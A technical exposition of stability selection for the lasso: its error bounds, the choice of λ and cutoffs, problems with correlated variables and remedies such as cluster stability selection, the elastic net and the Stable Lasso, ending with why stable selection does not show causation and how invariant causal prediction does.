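The original bound strictly applies only to frequencies computed over every possible half-sample, and a data set of only 15 observations has 6,435 of them. Shah and Samworth's bound holds for any number of pairs, even one. It also doesn't require exchangeability or the assumption about random guessing.

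In return, the bound limits a different kind of error. Call a variable's selection probability the chance that the lasso selects it in a fresh sample half the size of the dataset. The bound covers variables whose selection probability is at most some level θ, usually q/p, the level that random selection would give. For a cutoff above 0.5, the expected number of these variables that the procedure keeps is at most

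θ / (2π − 1)

times the number that a single half-sample fit would select. With q = 11, p = 150 and a cutoff of 0.9, this factor is about 0.09, so the procedure keeps at most 9% as many of them as a single fit does.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes this change in what counts as an error as the drawback of dropping the assumptions. An irrelevant variable that the lasso selects in 80% of samples does not count as an error, because its selection probability is high. Shah and Samworth defend the change by arguing that stability selection can only be as good as the method it repeats, and that a precise division into relevant and irrelevant variables doesn't help in understanding the procedure. Their bound fits the problem in the housing data quite well, since it concerns whether the lasso would select a variable again and doesn't require a true set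 of relevant variables.

Shah and Samworth also obtained tighter bounds by making assumptions about how the frequencies vary from dataset to dataset. One assumption is that the share of pairs in which the lasso selects a variable in both halves has a distribution with a single peak. With 50 pairs and a cutoff of 0.9, this lowers the bound from 1.25q²/p to about 0.43q²/p. For 150 variables, each fit could then select 18 variables instead of 11, and the expected number of low-probability selections would still be at most about one. If each fit selects 60 variables, the bound falls from 30 to about 10, which is still high.

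Shah and Samworth used a stronger assumption of this kind on data for 1,908 genes from 62 samples of colon tissue. They had each fit select eight genes and limited the expected number of low-probability selections to 0.5. With the original bound, they kept 1.1 genes on average and misclassified about 22% of the held-out samples when classifying them as cancerous or normal. With the tighter bound from the stronger assumption, they kept 5.1 genes on average and misclassified about 16%.

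*SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a system for forming biological hypotheses from genetic sequences, uses 50 complementary pairs to check the stability of its selected variables. It also notes that the bound is informative only with many candidates. With around ten, the bound can exceed the number of candidates.

### Choosing λ and the cutoff from the data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results depended little on the range of λ or on the cutoff, as long as the cutoff was between about 0.6 and 0.9. Later researchers have found cases where both choices matter.

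Nouraie and Muller choose λ by the stability of the whole selected set. They fit the lasso to the same half-samples at each λ, compute the Nogueira measure Φ, and take the smallest λ at which Φ reaches 0.75. If Φ never reaches 0.75, they take the smallest λ at which Φ is within one standard deviation (computed across the λ values) of its maximum. They then compare each variable's selection frequency at this λ with the cutoff, whereas the original method uses each variable's highest frequency across all λ. Fixing λ also fixes q, so the analyst can choose a cutoff and calculate the error bound, or choose an error bound and calculate the cutoff.

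In their simulations with two relevant variables out of 500, this rule made selection much more stable and reduced accuracy slightly. But both relevant variables already had selection frequencies of at least 0.994 at the λ chosen by cross-validation. The higher λ mainly stopped irrelevant variables from entering and leaving the selected set, and an ordinary frequency cutoff would exclude those with low frequencies anyway.

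The rule was more informative on a smaller riboflavin dataset, with 71 samples and no shuffled genes. Φ never reached 0.75, and at the fallback λ it settled only slightly above 0.2, which is poor agreement. Four genes had selection frequencies above 0.5, the highest at 0.606, so a cutoff of 0.6 would keep one gene and a cutoff of 0.9 would keep none. Φ took about 200 half-samples to settle, twice the number Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest.

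Huang, Muller and Tarr (2025), in *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection*, choose the cutoff from the data. They rank the variables by selection frequency and find the point that best divides them into a high group and a low group. The lowest frequency in the high group becomes the cutoff. When there are many variables, this method can select too many irrelevant ones, so a second version first repeats stability selection with the outcomes shuffled among the observations. It removes any variable whose frequency in the real data is below the 95th percentile of the frequencies in the shuffled data, then finds the dividing point among the rest.

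Huang and colleagues' hardest simulation had 20 observations and 1,000 variables, two of them relevant. Fixed cutoffs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 often missed both relevant variables because both had low selection frequencies. The second version chose cutoffs centred on about 0.2 and often selected the right number of variables, but the original error bound does not cover cutoffs below 0.5. When they raised these cutoffs to just above 0.5 to restore the guarantee, the procedure selected fewer than 0.2 variables on average.

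With 500 observations and 100 variables, 20 of them relevant, the guarantee came with a smaller loss of relevant variables but was still very conservative. With the strongest signal and a limit of five expected false selections, the procedure kept about 12 variables, nearly all of them relevant. It therefore missed about eight relevant variables, while making far fewer false selections than the limit allowed.

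In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) attribute this caution to loose bounds. Their method integrates each variable's selection frequency over the range of λ instead of taking the highest value. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter, so the analyst can keep more variables for the same limit on false selections.

Whichever version an analyst uses, an ordinary regression on the selected variables does not give valid p-values if it uses the same data. In *Inference after black box selection*, Markovic, Taylor and Taylor (2019) propose a correction that reruns the selection on slightly altered data.

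### Stabilising false discovery rate methods

Other methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant. A limit of 10% allows one false selection in a set of ten and five in a set of fifty. Some of these methods also involve random steps. Knockoffs, for example, compare each variable with an artificial copy that has similar correlations but no relation of its own to the outcome. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same data can select different variables.

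Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, introduced a procedure called the FDR Stabilizer to reduce this randomness:

1. Run the chosen method many times on the same data, each time with new random steps (they use 50 runs in their main simulations).
2. Combine each variable's importance scores from all the runs, for example by averaging them, and rank the variables by the result.
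3. Compute the average number of variables selected per run, rounded up, and select that many from the top of the ranking.

The selected set provably converges to a fixed set as the number of runs grows. The false discovery rate has also been shown to stay near its limit in large samples, provided that relevant variables reliably rank above irrelevant ones. This requirement is hard to meet when an irrelevant variable is a close substitute for a relevant one.

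The convergence result holds for a fixed dataset, so enough repetitions remove the variation that the method adds but not the variation between samples. With λ fixed, as it was in the housing experiment, the lasso has no random steps, so rerunning it on one subset would select the same variables every time. Sun and colleagues suggest adding subsampling for methods without random steps, but however many subsamples the analyst drew, they would all come from the same homes.

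### Half-samples and the ten housing subsets

A selection frequency from 100 half-samples is similar to the share of black cells in a row of the housing chart, but the two are not directly comparable, partly because the samples differ in size. A half-sample of the 51,808 homes has 25,904 homes, five times as many as a subset. Suppose a variable is uncorrelated with the others and has a true covariance of 0.06 with log value. With λ = 0.05, a normal approximation implies that the lasso selects it in about 76% of samples the size of a subset and 95% of samples the size of a half-sample, so the same variable can look unreliable in the subsets and stable in the half-samples. If the true covariance is 0.04 instead, the percentages are 24% and 5%.

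Two half-samples also share about half of their homes on average, whereas the ten subsets share none. All the half-samples come from one dataset, so they reproduce its chance patterns.

The effect is largest for a variable whose true covariance equals λ exactly. The lasso selects such a variable in half of all fresh samples, whatever their size. In ten separate subsets, it would usually select the variable about five times, and would select it nine or ten times in only about 1% of surveys. With half-samples, the result depends on the variable's covariance in the full dataset. If that covariance is one standard error above λ, the selection frequency is about 84%, and if it is one below, about 16%. Over many surveys, every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the variable reaches a cutoff of 0.9 in 10% of them. Drawing more half-samples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise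 estimate of the frequency in this dataset.

Shah and Samworth show that the half-sample frequency is an unbiased estimate of the selection probability at half the sample size, but an unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one dataset. Nouraie and colleagues also caution that subsampling one dataset does not guarantee stability across new samples from the population.

Beinrucker and colleagues extended the theory from two halves to L separate parts, with the split repeated as often as the analyst likes. Under assumptions like those of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, and if πL is a whole number, the expected share of irrelevant variables that the procedure keeps is at most

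(L(1 − π) + 1) · exp(−L·D)

where D = π log(π/θ) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − θ)) and θ is again q/p. For ten parts, a cutoff of 0.9 and 60 selections out of 150, D is about 0.55 and the bound is 0.8% of the irrelevant variables, or at most 1.2 variables. The corresponding bound for half-samples was 30. It is much harder for an irrelevant variable to be selected by chance in nine out of ten independent samples than in two out of two.

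The few unbroken lines in the housing chart are therefore good evidence that the lasso did not select those variables by luck, although an irrelevant variable could also produce an unbroken line if the lasso consistently selects it in place of a relevant one. Smaller parts give the lasso less information, which brings its selections closer to random guessing. Beinrucker and colleagues compared two, four and eight parts in simulations, and the number of relevant variables found differed only slightly.

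## Stability selection when variables are correlated

Stability selection compares each variable's own selection frequency with the cutoff, which causes trouble when several variables are substitutes. Suppose floor area, number of rooms and number of bedrooms all measure the size of a home about equally well, and the lasso selects exactly one of them in each half-sample, more or less at random. The counts over 100 half-samples might look like this:

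| Variable | Times selected | Kept at a cutoff of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 38 | No |
| Number of rooms | 34 | No |
| Number of bedrooms | 28 | No |
| Fireplace | 85 | Yes |

The analyst would keep the fireplace and discard all three measures of size, although the lasso selected one of them in every half-sample and size may be the strongest signal in the data. This problem is called vote splitting, after elections in which similar candidates divide their supporters and lose to someone less popular. If the lasso picks one of q equally good substitutes at random, each has a selection frequency near 1/q, so adding more measures of size makes it less likely that any of them will pass the cutoff.

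In practice the lasso sometimes keeps more than one substitute. In the earlier example, two equally relevant variables, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.95, and λ = 0.05. In fresh samples of 2,500 homes, the lasso selects each variable about 66% of the time and at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

An analyst with one survey of 5,000 homes wouldn't usually see 66% for both, because all the half-samples share that survey's chance patterns. By the same normal approximation, x₁ reaches a selection frequency of 0.9 in about 24% of surveys, and x₂ does so in another 24%. Stability selection with a cutoff of 0.9 therefore discards both variables in about half of surveys. In the other half it keeps only one, and which one it keeps depends on chance.

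### A theorem and a simulation

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that vote splitting can push the best predictors down the ranking. In their model, the outcome equals

β·Z + x₃ + noise

where β is slightly larger than 1. The analyst observes x₃ but not Z, which could be the true size of a home. In place of Z there are two proxies, x₁ and x₂, each equal to Z plus a little independent noise. Either proxy alone predicts the outcome better than x₃ does.

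As λ falls from a high value, the lasso selects one of the proxies first. The other proxy then adds little to the fit, so x₃ enters next. Faletto and Bien proved that the probability of this order approaches 1 as the sample grows, and that each proxy is equally likely to come first. If every half-sample fit stops after two variables, the selection frequency therefore tends to 1 for x₃ and to 1/2 for each proxy, so stability selection ranks x₃ first even though it is the weakest of the three predictors.

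The theorem covers a narrow case. The noise in the proxies has to shrink as the sample grows, β has to lie in an interval that shrinks toward 1, and the sample has to contain more than 44,000 observations. The simulation in the same paper is better evidence that the problem arises in ordinary samples.

Faletto and Bien simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 200 observations of 100 variables. Ten of the variables were proxies for a hidden variable that had a coefficient of 1.5, and each proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Ten more were independent variables with smaller coefficients, from 1 down to 0.32, and the other 80 were irrelevant. Faletto and Bien ranked the variables by selection frequency and took the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top eleven. For each set, they fitted an ordinary regression to 10,000 new observations and measured how far its predictions were from the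 true expected outcomes.

Stability selection tended to rank the weak variables above every proxy, and for most model sizes it predicted worse than the plain lasso. Based on the coefficients, a regression on all ten weak variables and no proxy has a mean squared error of 1.5² = 2.25, because it misses the hidden variable entirely. Replacing the weakest of the ten with any one proxy lowers the error to about 0.53.

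Yet stability selection had the highest Φ of the methods compared for most model sizes. While the lasso kept switching between proxies, stability selection left them out in nearly every dataset and selected the weak variables in order of their coefficients. The sets chosen by stability selection were stable partly because they consistently missed the strongest signal.

### Counting clusters instead of variables

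Faletto and Bien's remedy, cluster stability selection, counts how often the lasso selects any member of a group of substitutes:

1. Divide the variables into clusters. A variable without substitutes forms a cluster of its own.
2. Fit the lasso to complementary pairs of half-samples, as in Shah and Samworth's version of stability selection.
3. For each cluster, compute the share of fits in which the lasso selects at least one member.
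4. Keep the clusters whose share passes the cutoff.
5. Replace each of these clusters with a weighted average of its members, and use the averages in an ordinary regression.

In the housing example, the size cluster has a frequency of 1.00, so it passes the threshold. The analyst can weight its members equally, weight them in proportion to their selection frequencies, or give all the weight to the member with the highest frequency. Proportional weighting gives weights of 0.38 for floor area, 0.34 for rooms and 0.28 for bedrooms. The variables need to be standardised before averaging, because floor area in square feet would otherwise dominate the other two.

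Averaging the proxies improves the predictions because their errors partly cancel. Suppose Z has variance 1 and each of three proxies adds independent noise with variance 0.3. One proxy alone leaves about 23% of the variation due to Z unexplained, while the average of all three leaves about 9%. Faletto and Bien proved that the best weights are inversely proportional to each proxy's noise variance. Weights based on selection frequency did best in a simulation with five good proxies and ten poor ones, presumably because the lasso selected the good ones more often.

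Faletto and Bien also tested the method on 1,058 samples of thale cress, a small flowering plant, using 1,000 genetic markers to predict flowering time. Over 100 random splits of the data, the version with frequency-based weights gave the most accurate model. The versions that average variables were also the most stable at most model sizes. The comparison somewhat favours these versions because an average of many variables counts as only one variable towards model size. Faletto and Bien acknowledge this for their simulations.

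The analyst has to know or estimate the clusters, and the results depend on which clusters are used. For the plant data, Faletto and Bien put two markers in the same cluster if their correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value, or if a chain of such pairs connected them. In the housing data, bedrooms and bathrooms have a correlation of 0.54, so this rule would put them in the same cluster. An economist who wants to know what a second bathroom is worth would then have only an average of bathrooms, bedrooms and any other variables in the cluster.

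Large clusters also pass the cutoff more easily, since one selected member is enough. If each fit selects 60 of 150 variables at random, the selection frequency is 0.40 for a single variable but about 0.995 for a cluster of ten. The method's error bound, like Shah and Samworth's, excludes anything with a high probability of selection, so it would not count this cluster as an error. The analyst therefore needs a λ high enough that each fit selects few variables.

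Cluster stability selection doesn't identify which substitute matters. In Faletto and Bien's model, no substitute is the correct one, because the outcome depends on Z and the substitutes are only proxies for Z. The right conclusion is then that the size of a home matters, leaving open which measure of size. The documentation of the accompanying software, *cssr project*, fits this reading, since it describes the goal as selecting variables that are "useful for predicting" the outcome. But if one member of a cluster is relevant and the others aren't, the method can't identify the relevant one.

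### The elastic net

The elastic net also tends to keep substitutes together, and it doesn't need clusters. Zou and Hastie proposed it in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005), partly for genetics, where researchers who find one gene in a biological pathway usually want to find the others too. On the scale used here, it adds the ridge penalty, (λ₂/2) · Σⱼ βⱼ², to the quantity the lasso minimises.

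The squares make it cheaper to spread a coefficient over two variables than to load it onto one. If x₁ is alone in the model, its coefficient is now (c₁ − λ)/(1 + λ₂), and the elastic net leaves out x₂ when

c₂ − λ ≤ [ρ/(1 + λ₂)] · (c₁ − λ)

The elastic net's rule is the lasso's rule with the correlation divided by 1 + λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.25, a correlation of 0.95 has the same effect as a correlation of 0.76 in the lasso. In the sample with covariances of 0.102 and 0.098, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.052 and 0, while the elastic net gives 0.029 and 0.016. In samples of 5,000 homes, the elastic net keeps only one of the two variables about 2% of the time, compared with 57% for the lasso.

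Zou and Hastie proved a general version of this. If two variables have coefficients with the same sign, the difference between the coefficients is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, so it shrinks to zero as the correlation ρ approaches one. They also multiply all coefficients by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the double shrinkage, which doesn't change which variables are selected.

However, the elastic net also keeps irrelevant substitutes. In the earlier example, where only x₁ is relevant and x₂ is its substitute, the lasso selects x₂ in about 29% of samples of 5,000 homes, and the elastic net with λ₂ = 0.25 selects it in about 91%. This may suit a geneticist who plans to test the whole group in the laboratory. But an analyst who assumes that every selected variable is relevant would be wrong about x₂ more often than with the lasso, even though the selected set would look more stable.

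### The Stable Lasso

Other methods aim to keep only one of the substitutes, and the same one each time. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) calls this exclusive selection, as opposed to grouping selection, which keeps them all.

Only homes where x₁ and x₂ differ provide evidence of whether x₂ matters beyond x₁, and at a correlation of 0.95 there are few such homes. When both variables are equally relevant, ordinary least squares would need about 30,000 homes for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant coefficient on x₂. A method that always keeps one of them in a sample of 5,000 homes has to rely on something other than the data, such as a rule for breaking near-ties.

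The Stable Lasso, first circulated in November 2025 and since revised, uses a ranking. A procedure called Air-HOLP ranks the variables by how well they predict the outcome, using a form of ridge regression that takes their correlations into account. The variable with rank r then gets a penalty of

λ · (1 − 1/r)

The top-ranked variable has no penalty, the next has half of λ, the tenth has 90% of λ and the hundredth 99%.

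Suppose x₁ ranks first and x₂ second in the example with two equally relevant variables. The coefficient on x₁ is not shrunk, so x₁ accounts for more of the effect of x₂, and x₂ enters only if |c₂ − 0.95c₁| exceeds 0.025. This threshold is more than four standard errors from the average of c₂ − 0.95c₁, so the method selects x₁ alone in practically every sample. If x₂ ranks first, the method selects x₂ alone just as consistently. Ranking makes little difference further down the list. Two substitutes ranked tenth and eleventh have penalties of 0.0450 and 0.0455, so the method treats them almost as the ordinary lasso would.

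Nouraie and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 variables. The variables formed five groups, with correlations from 0.8 to 0.99 within each group, and one variable per group was relevant. The Stable Lasso had a median Φ of 0.75 and the best F1 score at every cutoff, while the ordinary lasso was the least stable method in the comparison. F1 combines the share of selected variables that are relevant with the share of relevant variables selected. The ranking therefore contained information about which variable in each group was relevant.

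The adaptive lasso, another weighted method, bases its penalties on a first lasso fit. It had an even higher Φ than the Stable Lasso but very poor accuracy. Nouraie and colleagues explain that any fixed set of unequal penalties tends to make selection more stable, because it favours the same variables in every half-sample. They warn that badly chosen penalties can stabilise the selection of irrelevant variables.

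They also applied the Stable Lasso to 22,575 genes measured in 60 mice, with the level of an enzyme as the outcome. The highest Φ was 0.054 for the lasso and 0.85 for the Stable Lasso. The Stable Lasso selected two genes, with frequencies of 1.00 and 0.88. One earlier analysis of the same problem had found the first gene, and a different one had found the second.

The increase in Φ is less impressive than it looks. Nouraie and colleagues compute the ranking once, from all the observations, and use the same penalties in every half-sample. Φ therefore doesn't reflect variation in the ranking, which could be large with 60 mice. The top-ranked gene also has no penalty, so the method will select it in essentially every half-sample, even if it is irrelevant.

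If two variables are equally relevant, each should rank first in about half of all surveys. An analyst who ranked the variables separately in each of the ten housing subsets could therefore find a Φ close to 1 within every subset, even though the choice between the two changed from subset to subset. The Stable Lasso uses the ranking to make that choice, which is sensible when the ranking is reliable, but the half-samples don't test whether it is.

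### Removing the correlations before selection

Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, use the same kind of ranking but change the variables instead of the penalties:

1. Rank the variables with Air-HOLP.
2. Leave the top-ranked variable as it is. Replace the next with the part of it that the first can't predict, the third with the part that the first two can't predict, and so on.
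3. Rescale these remainders to the same size and apply stability selection to them.

The remainders are uncorrelated, so the lasso treats each one separately. If floor area ranks above number of rooms, "rooms" now measures how many more or fewer rooms a home has than is usual for its floor area. In the two-variable example, this remainder has a covariance of 0.016 with the outcome, well below the λ of 0.05, so the lasso selects floor area and drops rooms in about 99% of samples of 5,000 homes. If rooms ranks above floor area, the lasso usually selects rooms and drops floor area instead.

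Nouraie and colleagues illustrate this with five variables, where x₂ is 0.8 times x₁. Whichever of the two comes first in the ranking is the only variable selected. They also prove that the irrepresentable condition holds for the new variables if each relevant variable ranks above every irrelevant one correlated with it. The problem then becomes finding such a ranking, and an analyst who knew that a ranking had this property would already know a good deal about which substitutes are relevant.

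Their most informative experiment tests the method with and without the ranking step. They simulated 50 observations of 500 variables in five correlated groups and made the last variable in each group the relevant one. Without the ranking, removing the correlations still raised the stability measure Φ, but the F1 score was zero at every cutoff because the method never kept a relevant variable. With the ranking, the method was more stable and more accurate than ordinary stability selection at most cutoffs.

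On the riboflavin data, with 71 samples, Φ rose from about 0.2 to 0.75, and the method kept two genes, with selection frequencies of 0.945 and 0.805. On data from 120 rats with 3,083 gene measurements, Φ rose from about 0.15 to 0.63. Nouraie and colleagues compute the remainders from all the observations before drawing any half-samples, so these figures have the same weakness as those for the Stable Lasso. On simulated data, removing the correlations was slightly more stable but less accurate than the Stable Lasso.

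The two methods also differ in what a selected variable means. In the Stable Lasso, it is the variable as the survey recorded it. After decorrelation, it is the part of that variable left after removing its correlation with higher-ranked variables. A finding that number of rooms doesn't matter therefore applies only once floor area is accounted for, and it depends on floor area being ranked higher.

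### Adding noise to the variables

*2D Stability Selection* (May 2026, since revised) addresses irrelevant variables that the lasso selects because the irrepresentable condition fails. The method adds random noise to every variable before each fit, repeats this at several noise levels, and averages each variable's selection frequency over the levels. It then ranks the variables by this average and keeps those above the largest gap between consecutive averages.

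Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduced the average selection frequency of the ten irrelevant variables in the example from 47% to 9%. The four weak relevant variables stayed above 50% up to a noise level of 0.4, but much more noise removed them as well.

On average, noise with standard deviation δ has the same effect as a ridge penalty with λ₂ = δ², so each fit is roughly an elastic net. It may seem odd that a penalty known for keeping correlated variables together can also exclude them. The explanation is in how the penalty changes the irrepresentable condition. If the relevant variables are uncorrelated with one another, the sum that has to stay between −1 and 1 becomes

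(A + δ² · c/λ) / (1 + δ²)

where A is the sum without noise and c is the irrelevant variable's own covariance with the outcome. More noise moves the sum away from A and towards c/λ.

Nouraie and colleagues work through a case where A = 1.125, so the lasso's condition fails. The five relevant variables have coefficients of different signs, and their contributions to c nearly cancel, leaving c = −0.1. With λ = 0.05, noise of δ = 0.5 lowers the sum to 0.5, so the condition holds. The irrelevant variable looks useful only in combination with the others, and the noise gives more weight to its weak relation to the outcome.

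They then simulated 200 datasets of this kind, with 400 observations and 1,000 variables, and either one or five irrelevant variables correlated with the relevant ones. For comparison, they ran stability selection with an ordinary elastic net and no noise.

| Method | Selected an irrelevant correlated variable (one / five present) | Found the exact true set (one / five present) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection with the lasso | 73% / 98.5% | 26.5% / 0.5% |
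| 2D stability selection | 5% / 0% | 68% / 8.5% |
| Stability selection with an elastic net | 2% / 2.5% | 79.5% / 78% |

Adding noise helps, but the elastic net excludes the irrelevant variables just as well and finds the true set more often. Nouraie and colleagues conclude that, for the lasso in this design, the improvement comes from the ridge effect and the noise doesn't need to be random. With only 100 observations, none of the three methods found the true set in more than 1.5% of datasets.

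This approach can use evidence in the data to tell a relevant variable from an irrelevant one, which a fixed ranking cannot do, but only if the irrelevant variable has a weak enough relation to the outcome on its own. In Zhao and Yu's example with coefficients of 2 and 3, that relation is too strong. A is 1.33 and c is 3.33, so at λ = 1 adding noise raises the sum from 1.33 towards 3.33, and no noise level makes the condition hold. Substitutes for a strong predictor usually resemble this case. If floor area raises the value of a home and number of rooms is irrelevant once floor area is known, number of rooms will still have a strong covariance with value, and adding noise will tend to keep both variables.

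## Whether a selected variable is a cause

A homeowner who learns that the lasso selected the number of bathrooms may conclude that adding one would raise the home's price. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The lasso selected the number of bathrooms.
2. So the number of bathrooms helps predict price, given the other variables.
3. So it belongs to the true model of price.
4. So adding a bathroom would change the price.

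Unstable selection is a reason to doubt that a selected variable adds predictive information beyond the other variables. If the lasso selects bathrooms in one subset and bedrooms in the next, with about the same accuracy, the number of bathrooms may add almost nothing once bedrooms are in the model. Stable selection removes much of this doubt, but the lasso can select an irrelevant variable in practically every large sample when the irrepresentable condition fails.

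The rest of the argument fails even if selection is perfectly stable, because "true model" has two meanings. It can mean the best linear prediction that unlimited data would allow, which is how Meinshausen and Bühlmann define the relevant variables. Statement 3 then follows from 2, but 4 doesn't follow from 3, because the best prediction only describes how characteristics and prices vary together among existing homes. "True model" can also mean the process that produces prices. Then 4 follows from 3, but 3 doesn't follow from 2, because a variable can help predict price without being part of that process.

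### Variables the lasso leaves out

A variable that the lasso does not select may still be important. When Mullainathan and Spiess fitted the lasso to 10,000 homes, it did not use the number of dining rooms. They warn against concluding that dining rooms are unimportant for house prices, given the other variables. The total number of rooms may have served as a substitute, and the lasso might have used dining rooms on another sample.

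Adding a dining room can raise a home's value even if the true coefficient on dining rooms is zero. Suppose buyers pay $100 per square foot and don't care how the space is divided. Among homes with the same floor area, those with a dining room sell for no more than the others, so the true coefficient is zero. But an owner who builds a 150-square-foot dining room makes the home larger and raises its value by $15,000. The coefficient excludes this gain because it measures price differences between homes of the same size.

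Mullainathan and Spiess also mention wages, where an economist might use the weight that an algorithm places on race to measure discrimination. That weight can change with the variables in the data even when the amount of discrimination stays the same. In an invented labour market, two racial groups are equally qualified, but employers prefer the first when they fill the better jobs. As a result, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second have jobs that pay $30 an hour, and everyone else earns $20. The groups' average wages are $26 and $23, and discrimination causes the whole gap. If the data include occupation, race adds nothing to the prediction, so its correct weight is zero. Without occupation, the weight is $3 before shrinkage.

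A nonzero weight on race doesn't prove discrimination. If pay depends on experience, and experience differs between racial groups but is missing from the data, race will help predict wages even when employers treat equally experienced workers alike.

### The property tax bill

A variable can pass every test of stability and still have no effect on the outcome. Consider a survey that records each home's floor area and property tax bill. Floor area is standardised and raises log value by 0.6 per standard deviation, and log value has a variance of 1. The city charges a fixed percentage of its own estimate of each home's value, so the log of the bill equals log value plus a constant and an estimation error with variance 0.25. With unlimited data, ordinary regressions for log value would give these results:

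| | Floor area only | Floor area and log tax bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on floor area | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Coefficient on log tax bill | – | 0.72 |
| R² | 36% | 82% |

The tax bill is a result of a home's value and has no effect on it, but it gets the larger coefficient, and including it hides most of the effect of floor area. With λ at 0.05, the lasso would select both variables in practically every subset of 5,180 homes and in every half-sample, so both would pass stability selection at any cutoff. With λ above 0.26, it would select only the tax bill and drop floor area, which does affect value.

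If every tax bill doubled, buyers would offer no more for homes, and might well offer less. Yet the regression with both variables, if read as a causal model, implies that home values would rise by about 65%.

Hold-out accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, because the tax bill improves the predictions. Athey (2019) points out in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* that a good causal model may predict much worse than an ordinary regression. In the example, the regression that gives the right effect of floor area has less than half the R² of the other one.

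Other selected variables may be proxies for unmeasured causes. Suppose that wealthy neighbourhoods raise home values and that their residents install more burglar alarms. The survey records alarms but not neighbourhood wealth, so wealth is an unmeasured confounder. If wealth has a standardised effect of 0.5 on log value and a correlation of 0.4 with alarms, the covariance of alarms with log value is 0.2. With 5,180 homes and a λ of 0.05, this covariance exceeds the penalty by more than ten standard errors, so the lasso would select alarms every time. Yet installing more alarms would not raise home values in this example, because it would not make the neighbourhoods wealthier.

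A perfect method of selecting predictors would select effects and proxies as well as causes. Statisticians call the smallest set of variables that contains all the available information about an outcome its Markov blanket. It typically includes the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. For example, a home's tax bill is an effect of its value, and the tax rate is another cause of the bill. A bill of $4,000 implies a value of about $400,000 if the rate is 1% and $200,000 if it is 2%, so the rate helps predict value once the bill is known. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) describes the Markov blanket as the best set of predictors when all the data come from one set of conditions, such as a single city or year.

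### Why random subsets cannot reveal causes

Mullainathan and Spiess describe the ten housing subsets as "multiple draws from the same data-generating process". If tax bills follow home values in that process, they do so in every subset. Agreement across the subsets, or across the half-samples in stability selection, would show only that sampling noise is small.

A larger survey would not show whether a selected variable is a cause. With data on millions of homes from the same city, an analyst could estimate the coefficient on the tax bill almost exactly but would still not know the effect of a tax rise. Economists call the question of whether unlimited data would reveal an effect "identification", and Athey writes that machine learning does not add much to it.

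Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, write that causality implies predictability and stability over many experimental conditions, "but not vice versa". If a relation breaks down when conditions change, that is therefore a reason to doubt that it is causal, but detecting the breakdown requires data from different conditions.

Pooling such data into one regression is not enough. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, give an example in which x₁ causes the outcome and x₂ is an effect of it. The true effects on the outcome are 1 and 0. In a single environment, least squares gives each variable a coefficient of 0.5. If x₂ also shifts from one environment to another, and these shifts have variance v, the coefficients in the pooled data are

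(1 + v)/(2 + v) for x₁ and 1/(2 + v) for x₂

With v = 8, the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1. They come closer to the true effects as the environments differ more, but x₂ never drops out completely. An analyst has to compare the environments with one another to exclude x₂.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a method. It relies on the fact that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when conditions change, as long as the change doesn't act on the outcome itself. The procedure is as follows:

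1. Group the data by environment.
2. For every possible set of variables, including the empty set, test whether a regression of the outcome on that set has the same coefficients and the same error variance in every environment.
3. Keep the sets that pass the test.
4. Return only the variables that appear in all of these sets.

To apply this to the tax example, add a second city where homes are half a standard deviation larger on average and the tax rate is twice as high. Assume that the tax rate doesn't affect what buyers pay and that the cities have no other relevant differences. With enough data, the tests come out like this:

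| Set of variables | Comparison of the two cities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average value is higher in the second city | Rejected |
| Tax bill | The same bill goes with a lower value in the second city | Rejected |
| Floor area | No difference | Accepted |
| Floor area and tax bill | The same bill and floor area go with a lower value in the second city | Rejected |

The method returns floor area and leaves out the tax bill.

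A set can pass the test even if some of its variables aren't causes. For example, if larger homes more often have a porch, but porches don't affect value, the set of floor area and porch passes too. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and nothing that the outcome affects, so the smallest is the set of direct causes. Keeping only the variables common to all the sets that pass therefore removes the porch.

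If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every variable the method returns is a direct cause. The set of direct causes is invariant, so it passes its test with at least that probability. The method returns only variables that appear in every accepted set, so when the set of direct causes passes, every returned variable belongs to it.

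This guarantee requires that the environment not affect the outcome directly and that the analyst not define environments by the outcome or anything it affects. The second condition rules out grouping homes by tax bill. The basic version also assumes a linear relation and no unmeasured confounder between the outcome and its causes. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments.

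Random subsets meet these conditions but do not differ in useful ways. If an analyst used the ten housing subsets as environments, the average log value would be the same in all of them apart from chance. The empty set would pass the test at least 95% of the time, and the method would return no variables. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) explains that causes generally become easier to detect as the environments become more numerous and varied.

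Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, where deleting a gene shows directly what it affects. They had activity measurements for 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 samples with one gene deleted, and used the two kinds of sample as environments. They checked each predicted cause against a sample in which that gene was deleted, which they had left out of the analysis. A prediction counted as correct if the deletion moved the activity of the gene it was predicted to affect into the most extreme 1% of its normal range at either end. Six of the method's eight checkable predictions were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. Only one or two of each alternative method's top eight predictions were correct.

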